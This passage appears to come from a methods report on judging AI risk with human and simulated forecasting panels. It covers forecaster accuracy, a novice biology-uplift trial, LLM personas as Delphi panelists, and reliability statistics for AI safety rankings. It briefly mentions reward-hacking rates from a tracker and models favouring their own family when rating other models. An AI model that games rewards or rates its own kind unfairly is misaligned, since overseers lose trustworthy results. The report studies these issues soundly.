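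The participants expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and they forecast at least 30 times as much carbon capture from the air as there was in 2024, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was far more accurate than a typical individual and seemed slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but it was no more accurate than continuing the trend. A panel on AI safety should therefore publish the trend beside its own forecast and explain any difference.

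### Experts against trained forecasters

Superforecasters earned their name by predicting events such as elections and wars, usually no more than a year or so ahead. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. This skill may not carry over to a technology that changes quickly.

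In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall, and both did far better than educated members of the public. On the four AI benchmarks, the experts were less wrong than the superforecasters. In the institute's later survey, which asked 77 people to predict the result of a laboratory trial, superforecasters were the most accurate group and virologists the least accurate.

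Superforecasters tend to give lower probabilities of dramatic change than experts do, which may explain these results without any difference in skill. Their low forecasts were less accurate when AI progress was fast, and more accurate when the people in the trial achieved little. Superforecasters don't always give lower figures, though. In the 2022 tournament, they did so for most biological catastrophes, but their figure for natural pathogens was slightly higher than the biorisk experts' (1% against 0.85%), as Williams notes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* In spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters expected AI to master eight-hour tasks in 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

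Accuracy on short-term questions hasn't shown whose forecasts of disasters to believe. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert in the 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The institute later found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their views on long-term risks. The ministry should recruit both experts and superforecasters and report their answers separately.

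### Novices in a laboratory

Biology tests measure a model's knowledge, but not whether it can help a beginner do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned about half to use only the internet, and the rest to use the internet and the leading language models of summer 2025, without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, the novices worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

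Parry and colleagues collected forecasts before the results were known:

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Five of the 76 people with only the internet succeeded, compared with four of the 77 who also had language models. The difference isn't statistically significant, and the ratio has an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people would succeed with language models. But the ratio they predicted, 2.3, is inside that interval, so the trial doesn't rule out that the models doubled the chance of success. Hong and colleagues estimate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of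 the odds.

Other results hint at some benefit. The language-model group did better on cell culture, by 68.8% to 55.3%, and got further through the steps of most tasks. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but their ratio of 1.3 was the closest to that estimate. This could be luck, because the sample included only 17 virologists and a ratio of two medians is a crude measure. Still, it shows that the best forecasters of an absolute risk need not be the best at judging how two conditions compare, which is the skill needed to compare systems.

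The trial also included only beginners, who received a working laboratory and all the materials, and it used models that have since been replaced by much stronger ones. It can't show how much today's models would help a trained biologist.

### From capability to harm

Panels have thus expected AI to pass difficult tests later than it did, and to help novices in the laboratory more than it did. The first error lowers an estimate of harm and the second raises it. Suppose a panel gives a model a 10% chance of gaining a dangerous ability next year, and a 10% chance that someone then causes a disaster with it. The panel's estimate of the risk is 1%. If the true figures are 50% and 2%, the risk is also 1%, so the panel is right by accident. Someone who knew only the panels' record on tests, and so corrected only the first figure, would raise the estimate to 5%.

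Learning the trial's results changed opinions on harm only a little. Of the 65 people who answered the institute's follow-up survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median would be 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of participants succeeded with newer models and 5% without. So they expect a fivefold effect in the laboratory to roughly double the risk, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill. Nobody has a record of accuracy in predicting how laboratory results affect the risk of an outbreak.

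Without such a record, panels can give very different answers. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The 272 experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave dangerous AI capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of causing one by the same year, about 70 times as high. Some of the gap comes from how "catastrophe" was defined, since Saeri and colleagues counted financial losses above $100 billion and severe damage to democracy. At least one of the panels may also be badly wrong. If no catastrophe occurs by 2030, the lower forecast will score better, but that outcome would be likely even if the higher forecast were right.

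When a panel has a track record, organisers can openly adjust its forecasts for past errors. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from a group that surveys political scientists about American democracy, prints experts' forecasts beside versions adjusted for their past pessimism. The ministry could do the same for test results by raising its experts' forecasts of how well attackers' AI tools will perform. It shouldn't apply the same correction to their estimates of theft. It should also check whether the experts underestimate both agents equally. If B gets a new model every month and A gets one a year, an outdated view of AI will distort the estimates for B more.

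## Using language models as panel members

The ministry needs only 12 estimates, which a human panel can give in a day. SaferAI's nine models of cyberattacks needed thousands of estimates, and Murray and colleagues say that human experts take weeks or months to work through a single model. A panel that slow can't keep its estimates current for AI systems that change every few weeks.

Some researchers ask language models to play the experts. They give one model several descriptions of imaginary specialists, called personas, and treat each persona's answer as one expert's estimate.

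### A Delphi panel without people

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) uses five personas for questions about cybercrime: a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, an intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. It follows the steps of an ordinary Delphi study. Each persona gives an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons, then revises after reading an anonymous summary of the panel's estimates and arguments. A language model also writes the summary.

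Using language models as panel members costs very little. Repeating SaferAI's ransomware exercise cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and took about 11 minutes with either. Newer models have since replaced both.

### Tests against known answers

Nobody knows the true probability that a criminal group will succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the personas on numbers they could check. They took the scores of AI agents on three hacking benchmarks, hid one score at a time, and asked the personas to estimate it from the others. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the remaining scores gave errors of 12.3 to 20 points.

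The models don't seem to have simply reproduced the answers from their training data. When Lorenz and Fritz asked for the Cybench scores without showing the models any other results, the average error rose from 4.5 to 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9 to 13.4 for Opus 4.1.

But these tests used only one round, so they provide no evidence that exchanging reasons helps. Predicting a test score from similar scores is also much easier than predicting what criminals will do with a model, which is the question SaferAI's human experts disagreed on. The personas' plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark, so organisers shouldn't treat them as 90% intervals.

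Lorenz and Fritz also checked whether the estimates depended on the evidence. On Cybench, the correlation between estimated and true scores was 0.97 with full information and −0.22 when they withheld the names of the agents and the benchmark. The contrast is less dramatic than it looks, because hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores, so someone who always guessed that average would get a correlation of −1.

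Most of the improvement came from naming the agents. This is awkward for a comparison of products, where organisers hide names to prevent favouritism. A simulated panel may do badly without the names, but if it is given them, it may rely on what its training data contains about each company. The organisers should run the panel with and without names and compare the results.

### Comparisons with human panels

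Lorenz and Fritz next asked the personas the questions from SaferAI's Cybench pilot. On average, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from group A's by 5 points, and Opus 4.1's differed by 12.8. The two human groups differed from each other by about 17 points. Nobody has established which human group is right, so the agreement between GPT-5.1 and group A doesn't show that either is right.

In the ransomware exercise, the simulated panels gave probabilities close to the human ones but differed widely on quantities. These are the median final estimates for an AI system that can solve the hardest test task:

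| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the medians gives about 12,000 attacks a year for the human experts and about 157,000 for Opus 4.1. The written reasons don't explain the difference. Both models' reasons included the same limits, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but their estimates allowed for very different growth within those limits.

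Another disagreement came from the wording of a question. SaferAI's background sheet gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks. The human experts estimated the average among victims who pay, which is what SaferAI wanted. Four of the five personas on each model multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, which is a fair reading of the question.

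The second round then made the Opus 4.1 panel worse. Its fifth persona had started near the intended figure, at $575,000, but cut its estimate to $275,000 after learning that it was an outlier. The equivalent persona on GPT-5.1 kept its estimate and suggested that the others had mixed up the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran it again, which would have required SaferAI to call back nine people. This time, every persona started within 6% of $550,000.

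Opus 4.1's written reasons did not reveal the cause. The multiplication appeared only in its reasoning trace, the working text that a model produces before its answer. Organisers should therefore save these traces where the developer makes them available.

A simulated panel can also update its estimates when new evidence arrives. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a 2019 expert study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. Adding observations from after 2018 lowered GPT-5.1's median estimates by 11% to 28%. Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that this change was correct, and the estimates for the study's later dates can't be checked for centuries.

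### SaferAI's simulated experts

SaferAI created its own simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas. According to the method paper by Murray and colleagues, the model first analyses what an AI system able to solve a given test task could do. It then proposes a range, checks for over- and underconfidence, considers what its figure would mean in practice, and gives a final estimate. SaferAI used only one round because a second had not changed the quality of the estimates much in early trials.

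On the ransomware questions, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Such differences grow when organisers multiply the factors. For example, if the simulated estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success are each half the human estimates, the simulated expected damage is an eighth of the human figure. In SaferAI's results, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one.

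Sonnet 4.5 gave lower quantities than the human experts, while Opus 4.1, from the same company, gave much higher ones. The two studies used different instructions, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, organisers can't correct simulated estimates by multiplying them by a standard factor.

The simulated experts also differed less from each other than the human experts did, and often gave ranges that were too narrow and symmetrical. Such ranges can lower the mean even if the best guess stays the same. In the earlier example, a theft most likely to cost €60,000 had a mean cost of €110,000, because the damage could reach €400,000. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess of €60,000 but gives a range of €30,000 to €90,000, the mean falls to €60,000.

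Murray and colleagues think this partly explains the strange result that, in two of the nine scenarios, the AI of the time seemed to make attackers less dangerous than they were without it. The model's responses also included the argument that AI tools would get in the attackers' way. This is possible, but skilled attackers could stop using a tool that didn't help.

Some simulated estimates fell as the test tasks got harder. The question stated that the AI system could also solve all the easier tasks, so the estimates should not have fallen. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model's estimates may reflect the tasks' difficulty more accurately than their own ranking, or give too much weight to each task's relevance, but neither would justify a fall. A simple program can find every contradiction of this kind.

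### Why a hundred personas are not a hundred experts

Agreement among personas on one model is weaker evidence than agreement among experts with different training and information, because the personas all draw on the same training and a mistake in one is likely to appear in the rest. The earlier formula for the error of a human panel's average applies here too. If the errors of any two personas have correlation *ρ*, then *n* personas are worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent experts. With *ρ* = 0.6, five personas are worth about 1.5 experts and a hundred are worth about 1.66. Adding more never brings the total to two, because the variance of their mean never falls below 0.6 times the variance of a single estimate. Any bias they all share adds further error, which averaging doesn't reduce.

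The correlation of 0.6 is invented, and organisers can measure the real one only on questions with known answers. But Lorenz and Fritz found signs that personas add little variety. In the first round of the ransomware exercise, personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the feedback, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models fell only to 4.4. Someone using a single model would have seen near-perfect agreement and not known that another model disagreed. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round spread and the differences between models.

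Using models from several companies helps only up to a point, because companies train their models on much of the same text. If errors have a correlation of 0.6 within a model and 0.3 between models, a very large panel split equally among three models is equivalent to 2.5 independent experts. Adding more models cannot raise this above 3.3.

### How good automated forecasters have become

The best argument for simulated panels is that language models now forecast ordinary events very well. In tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus, the ten best bots compete as a team against ten professional forecasters. Wilson reported on 1 December that the bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to show which team is better. In February, Metaculus (2026) had published projections that AI could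 overtake the professionals by mid-2027.

The professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding weaker forecasters made the bot team much worse.

An AI system also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup in September, according to the Hindustan Times. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company compares such tournament results to exhibition matches. He thinks that AI forecasters are now close to human ones, but that they are still sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

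In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on the institute's own benchmark. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from a single exercise in 2024. The company has an obvious interest in the matter, but a new contest would still be better evidence.

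On the market questions, forecasters also receive the current market price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous forum writer, found that none of 527 forecasters had reliably beaten that price by 11 August. The 527 included the superforecasters' median forecast, so the result is not specific to AI. But a panel estimating how many criminals will attack an email agent has no market price to start from.

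Risk models also depend on conditional questions, such as how likely an attack is to succeed if an AI system can solve a certain task. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the article. The experts interviewed for the article thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts. A good tournament record therefore makes a model worth testing on risk questions, but does not show that it will do well on them.

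### When models rate models

A simulated panel may have to judge a system built on the same model as its own members. Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own work, or that of related models, above equally good work by others. Suppose agents A and B run on models from different companies, and the ministry asks each company's model to rate both agents' logs out of 100:

| | Agent A | Agent B | A's lead |
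|---|---|---|---|
| Model from A's company | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Model from B's company | 74 | 76 | −2 |

If both models favour their own company's system equally, A's real lead is four points, the average of 10 and −2, and favouritism shifts each result by six. The ministry can't know that the favouritism is equal, so it should also ask a model from a third company. Removing the names from the logs helps, but a model may still recognise a familiar style.

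The risk that a model favours its own family is smaller when the rating leaves little room for taste. Lorenz and Fritz had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sort the reasons given by people, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 into types of argument. They accept that GPT-5.5 may be biased towards its own family, but expect the bias to be small for descriptive labels. It is easier to judge fairly whether a text mentions a baseline than which of two systems is safer.

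Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is a harder case because Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its AI research its Claude models lead. The index overstates automation if the raters give Claude too much credit, and understates it if they tend to credit the human who asked for the work. A constant bias would distort the trend less than the level, but a change of rating model could be mistaken for a change in the research. To rule this out, each new rating model should rescore a fixed sample of old work. Another company's model and people who haven't seen the ratings should also score part of that sample.

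### Making a simulated panel usable

Organisers should start with seed questions, including some about quantities, because simulated experts have differed most from human ones on those. The answers must be unpublished, or at least newer than the model's training data and impossible for the model to find online. *AI forecasting in 2026* is sceptical of claims that AI matches superforecasters when theetests used questions that had already been resolved, because the answers can leak into the test. The errors on the seed questions also show how strongly the personas and models share mistakes, which can't be judged from their agreement on the real questions.

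The panel should include models from at least three companies, preferably companies that don't supply agent A or B. This need not weaken the panel. In the benchmark tests by Lorenz and Fritz, the open-weight models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 did about as well as GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, although the two open-weight models came out after the benchmarks and their training data might have included some of the answers. The report should give each model's result separately, because a pooled figure would hide the most important disagreements.

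People then need to check a sample of the simulated answers. SaferAI had one cybersecurity expert review every simulated value for plausibility. This catches absurd answers, but a reviewer who sees a reasonable-looking figure may anchor on it. It is better to have several experts answer a random tenth of the questions, plus extra questions about quantities, before they see the simulated answers. If the experts' and simulated estimates of the number of attackers differ by a factor of three, the organisers should give all questions of that kind to people.

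Because the ministry has only 12 questions, it should leave the estimates to human experts and first use the models to test the wording. It can put each draft question to several models and look for answers that cluster around two figures, as they did around $165,000 and $550,000. This takes a few minutes and a few dollars, and the ministry can fix the question before its experts read it.

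## Testing whether a panel's ranking is reliable

Suppose the ministry's experts have finished their ratings and agent A comes out ahead of agent B. The minister may ask whether other experts would also have put A first (agreement), whether the same experts would do so again next month (stability), and whether A really is safer (validity). A yes to one question doesn't imply a yes to the others. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, imagine two committees that both choose research papers by counting their references. The committees would agree with each other, and would presumably agree again next year, but neither would have judged the papers' quality.

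### Three measures of agreement

When experts give grades that can be treated as numbers, the usual measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation:

ICC = *S*/(*S* + *R* + *E*)

Here *S* is the variance between systems, *R* is the variance from some experts being stricter than others, and *E* is the remaining variance, such as that from one expert's particular opinion of one system. A value of 1 means all the variation is between systems, and a value near 0 means almost none of it is.

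Cortes and Lawrence estimated these variances for about 6,000 review scores from the 2014 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They got 1.28 for the papers, 0.24 for the reviewers' strictness and 1.27 for the rest, which gives an intraclass correlation of 0.46. If every expert rates every system, strictness doesn't affect the order, so *R* can be left out, which raises the correlation to 0.50. The ministry should leave *R* out when choosing between A and B, but keep it when checking whether A meets a minimum score, because a strict panel might fail an agent that a lenient one would pass.

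For categories such as "pass" and "fail", Krippendorff's alpha is more suitable, and it also copes with missing ratings:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the same ratings were shuffled at random. Alpha is 1 when experts agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as much as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less than that.

If the categories have an order, the analyst should use a version of alpha that gives more weight to larger disagreements. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated how chatbots responded to users at risk of suicide. Their most common disagreement, which made up 27.5% of the 229 disagreements, was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm". The unordered version of alpha would give this disagreement the same weight as one between "Best Practice" and a slightly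 lower rating.

When experts rank the systems, Kendall's *W* measures how similar their rankings are:

*W* = 12*Q*/(*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

Here *m* experts rank *n* systems. The analyst adds up the ranks each system received, and *Q* is the sum of squared differences between these totals and their average. *W* runs from 0 to 1, with a correction for ties. For the 21 experts whose votes on agents A, B and C formed a circle, all three totals are 42, so *W* is 0 even though every expert had a firm ranking.

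All three measures depend on which systems the panel rates. For example, if each of the six domains in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades is treated as a judge that ranks the nine companies, *W* is 0.88 for all nine but 0.37 for the bottom five, because most of the agreement is about which companies belong near the top. Similarly, adding an obviously dangerous agent to the ministry's list would probably raise the panel's agreement without helping anyone choose between A and B.

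### How many experts a panel needs

An average of several ratings is more reliable than one rating. If a single expert's reliability is *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *n* experts:

*r*ₙ = *nr*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.2, seven experts reach 1.4/2.2, or about 0.64. Reaching 0.9 takes 36 experts.

Few organisers can recruit that many. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe how the OECD looked for computer scientists to judge what AI could do in a school science test. It contacted 170 experienced researchers, and 18 completed the survey. At that rate, a panel of 36 would require about 340 invitations. The OECD's trials suggested that small groups give similar average results to large ones, but members of each group can still disagree deeply with one another.

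Reliability also limits validity. Under the usual assumption of random error, a rating with reliability *r* can't have a correlation above √*r* with the truth. For the seven experts' average, that limit is 0.80, and the actual correlation could be far lower if they share a mistake. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), an AI judge agreed with a clinician on the same chatbot exchange slightly better than another clinician did, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.41. But a perfect measure of what the clinicians had in common would have had a correlation of √0.41, or 0.64, with one clinician's ratings, and even that wouldn't show that the clinicians were right.

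### Why a second panel is a better test

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that the experts' errors are independent. In 2014, the NeurIPS programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, measured agreement between panels directly by sending about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. One committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

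If a single reviewer's reliability is 0.50 and each paper has three reviewers, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.75 between the two committees' average scores. The actual correlation was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with their model, but they compare it with 0.50, the prediction for single reviewers. One possible reason for the shortfall is that reviewers on the same committee discussed the papers and moved towards each other, so they agreed more than they would have independently. Members of each group in the Cybench pilot also moved towards each other through discussion. Agreement within one panel can therefore overstate how far a second panel would agree with it.

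*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger version of the experiment, run in 2021. Two committees disagreed on 23.0% of 882 papers, compared with 35.1% expected if they had accepted papers at random, which gives an alpha of about 0.35. The 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, and these count as agreements. Without them alpha is 0.31, although the committees would probably have agreed to reject many of them.

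Some of the disagreements were narrow, and the committees differed on only 16.0% of papers if borderline decisions count as agreement. They agreed much less on which papers were best. One committee chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but they had only three in common. A safety panel may likewise find it easy to reject a bad agent but very hard to rank the good ones.

The committees also flagged papers that might raise ethical problems. One flagged 23 and the other 22, and again they agreed on only three. If the ministry lets any expert flag a disqualifying fault, it should have the whole panel check each flag. An agent with no flags may just have had less suspicious reviewers.

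To test the validity of the review scores, Cortes and Lawrence counted the citations the 2014 papers had received seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, there was almost no correlation between scores and citations (0.05, with citations on a logarithmic scale). Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to get more citations. The comparison is a little unfair to the reviewers, because the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which left less variation to predict, and because citations partly measure fashion. Still, measuring how much the reviewers agreed with each other would not have shown whether their scores predicted citations.

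### Disagreements that more experts won't fix

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute training session, each psychiatrist scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors without knowing which model had written it. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the factors. Jafari and colleagues follow the convention that a value below 0.40 is poor and a value of 0.75 or more is excellent.

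Pooling all the factors gave a reliability of 0.27 for one psychiatrist and 0.53 for the average of three, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. The formula also predicts a reliability of 0.9 for the average of 25. However, the interviews suggest that this average would mainly reflect which schools of thought the organisers had recruited from.

The clearest example is the factor for whether a chatbot was open about its limits. One psychiatrist gave high marks only if the chatbot stated that it was an AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of the answers a 2. Another was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help, and gave an average score of 3.8. Alpha for this factor was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues describe as worse than chance.

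That figure is easy to misread, because someone who gives nearly every answer a 2 is applying a stricter standard than her colleague, not reversing the order. If the ministry only wanted to rank the chatbots, her strictness wouldn't affect the order, but her scores would barely distinguish one chatbot from another. If it wanted to know whether any chatbot was acceptable, the two standards would lead to opposite answers, and someone would have to choose between them.

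A low coefficient can also mean that the answers hardly differ. One psychiatrist's average scores on the two factors for potential harm were above 4.7 out of 5, so the scores varied little from answer to answer. Organisers should therefore publish the size of the disagreements as well as a coefficient. Jafari and colleagues did so, and found that the psychiatrists' scores were further apart for answers about suicide than for answers about attention disorders. They call suicide and self-harm the most disputed topics, although their table shows very slightly more disagreement over answers about hallucinations.

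Better instructions help with only some disagreements. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a study of chatbots' conversations with teenagers, gave its three clinicians two training sessions, and their alpha was still 0.55. The researchers attribute this to real differences in judgement about when a criterion applies. A panel can at least record separately whether each expert thinks a criterion applies, so that an expert who thinks a warning was unnecessary isn't confused with one who thinks the warning was bad.

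### Agreement in discussion but not in ratings

For the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023), 11 computer scientists judged whether the AI of 2021 could answer each question in a test of adults' literacy. At least two thirds of those with a definite opinion agreed on 48 of the 57 questions. With four more experts, the panel reached the same level of agreement on only 18 of the 56 numeracy questions.

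The gap is even wider after accounting for chance. Given how many experts answered each question, coin tosses would have produced a two-thirds majority on about 21 literacy questions and 15 numeracy questions. The numeracy panel therefore reached that majority only slightly more often than expected by chance. Yet its members were more confident, answering "maybe" or "don't know" 12% of the time compared with 20% for literacy. Some held opposing views, with five experts giving AI an average numeracy rating of 20% or less and four giving it 80% or more.

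Much of the disagreement arose because experts interpreted the question differently. Some imagined a system trained for each narrow task, and others imagined one system that could handle the whole test. The OECD rewrote the instructions and gave them to the four extra experts, who found them clear. Their ratings still ranged from very low to very high, although all four thought AI would be able to pass the test within about a year. Three of them apparently counted that as a yes, because the instructions allowed for development work, while the fourth rated the AI that existed at the time.

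The experts could revise their ratings after the group discussions, but none did. Baret and colleagues report that the experts usually reached a broad consensus in discussion, but it never appeared in their ratings. The experts may have really agreed, or they may have been more polite in a meeting than in a questionnaire. The ministry can find out which by having its experts answer again before they leave the room, as the IDEA protocol requires.

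The OECD then turned to test results and asked experts to interpret them. For its AI Capability Indicators, described in *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, about 30 experts helped build nine scales with five levels each, covering abilities such as language and social interaction. Another 25 researchers reviewed the scales. The scales rely on expert judgement where no good test exists, which is often the case at the highest levels. The chapter doesn't report how far the experts agreed, so a reader can't tell whether a rating was unanimous or narrowly decided. The OECD planned to add a monthly expert survey in 2026, which could show the spread of opinion if the OECD publishes the individual answers.

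### Whether two systems can be told apart

A coefficient describes the whole set of systems, but the minister usually wants to compare two of them. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, a gap of 0.27. Whether another panel would also put OpenAI ahead depends on how much the reviewers' scores differed.

Suppose seven independent people grade each company, and their scores for each company have a standard deviation of 0.5. Each average then has a standard error of 0.5/√7, or 0.19. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/7), or 0.27, which is as large as the gap. The 95% range for the difference runs from about −0.25 to 0.79. With no other information, there would be about an 84% chance that OpenAI would still lead if the panel were very large.

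This calculation treats the companies as if different people had graded them. When the same people grade both, a strict reviewer lowers both scores and the difference is less affected. If *σ* is the standard deviation and *c* is the correlation between reviewers' scores for the two companies, the standard error becomes

*σ*√(2(1 − *c*)/*n*)

With *c* = 0.8, it falls from 0.27 to 0.12, and the 84% rises to about 99%. The institute's reviewers graded every company in their assigned domains, so the true uncertainty may well be smaller than first calculated. Nobody outside the institute can check this, because it keeps individual grades confidential and doesn't publish their spread.

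The average gap between two companies doesn't show how much the reviewers agree. Suppose all seven reviewers on one panel put OpenAI 0.27 ahead of Google DeepMind, while on another panel four put OpenAI one point ahead and three put Google DeepMind 0.7 ahead. Both panels have the same average gap, but the order is clear only on the first. The institute could help readers judge how reliable its ranking is, without revealing any reviewer's grades, by publishing the standard error of the difference for each pair of companies.

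With more than two systems, a rank range is easier to read than a table of pairs. To calculate one, the analyst can use the bootstrap, a method that imitates new panels by redrawing the old one. For a panel of seven, it works like this:

1. Draw seven reviewers at random from the original seven, allowing the same person to come up more than once.
2. Keep each drawn reviewer's grades for all the systems together, recalculate the averages and rank the systems.
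3. Repeat this a few thousand times, and give each system the range of ranks that covers the middle 90% of the results.

Suppose five reviewers grade agent A one step above B, and two grade B two steps above A. On average, A leads by a seventh of a step. It comes first in 68% of redrawn panels and second in the rest, so both agents have a rank range of 1 to 2. The ministry should report a tie and choose between them on price or something else it can measure.

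The bootstrap can only reuse the opinions of reviewers who were on the panel. If nobody who distrusts open-weight models took part, no redrawn panel will include that view. The bootstrap also understates the uncertainty for small panels, by about 7% with seven reviewers.

### Stability, and agreement between indexes

The institute's index can also be compared with its own previous edition. Spearman's rank correlation does this by taking the difference *d* between each company's two ranks:

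*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1))

Eight companies appear in both the December 2025 and July 2026 editions. The top three kept their order. Below them, xAI fell from fourth to seventh, Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and Alibaba Cloud rose from last of the eight to sixth. Z.ai and DeepSeek took fifth and seventh place in December, and their letter grades don't show which was ahead. The correlation between the two orders is 0.79 or 0.64, depending on which was ahead. For the five companies below the top three, it is 0.1 or −0.5, so the earlier order would not have helped predict the later one.

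Some of these companies may really have changed in seven months, and the index itself changed too. To separate the two, organisers can include a few old evidence packs in a later round, with the names removed, and see whether the reviewers give the same grades. The ministry would only need each expert to rate agent A again a month later, from the same pack and without seeing their earlier answer.

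Comparing different indexes is harder, because few rate the same things. The reward-hacking rates from Gray Swan's tracker allow a rough comparison with the institute's ranking for four companies. From lowest rate to highest, the tracker's order is OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, while the institute's order is Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The rank correlation is 0.6, but five of the 24 possible orderings of four companies would give a correlation at least that high, so this could easily be luck. The comparison also uses only one model per company, and Google's was from its Flash line.

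Even a precise correlation would need interpreting, because the Artificial Analysis index rates models and the institute's index rates companies. A company could deserve a high place in one and a low place in the other. If both indexes were meant to measure the same thing, a disagreement would show a problem with at least one of them.

Agreement between indexes is weaker evidence when they share sources. The Future of Life Institute uses evidence from SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, as well as public benchmarks from Stanford and the Center for AI Safety that any other index can use. If half the variation in each of two indexes' scores comes from shared evidence and the other half from independent random error, their scores will have a correlation of 0.5 even if the shared evidence is completely wrong. An analyst could check for this by removing the shared evidence and recalculating the correlation,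 but only for indexes with fixed, published weights.

### What a comparison should disclose

A published comparison should include the exact questions, the instructions, and the direction of every scale. Jafari and colleagues say in their method that 5 is the best score on every factor, but in their results they interpret high harm scores as meaning more harm. A reader therefore can't tell whether the psychiatrist with averages above 4.7 found the answers almost harmless or very dangerous.

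The report should also include the evidence pack, with dates and product versions, so that others can give it to a second panel. If parts of the pack are secret, the report should list what they cover and who has seen them. It should list each expert's first and final ratings under a code, keeping each person's ratings of all the systems together. If colleagues on a small panel might recognise someone from their scores, the organisers can instead publish the spread of the differences between systems and let an outside analyst check the full data.

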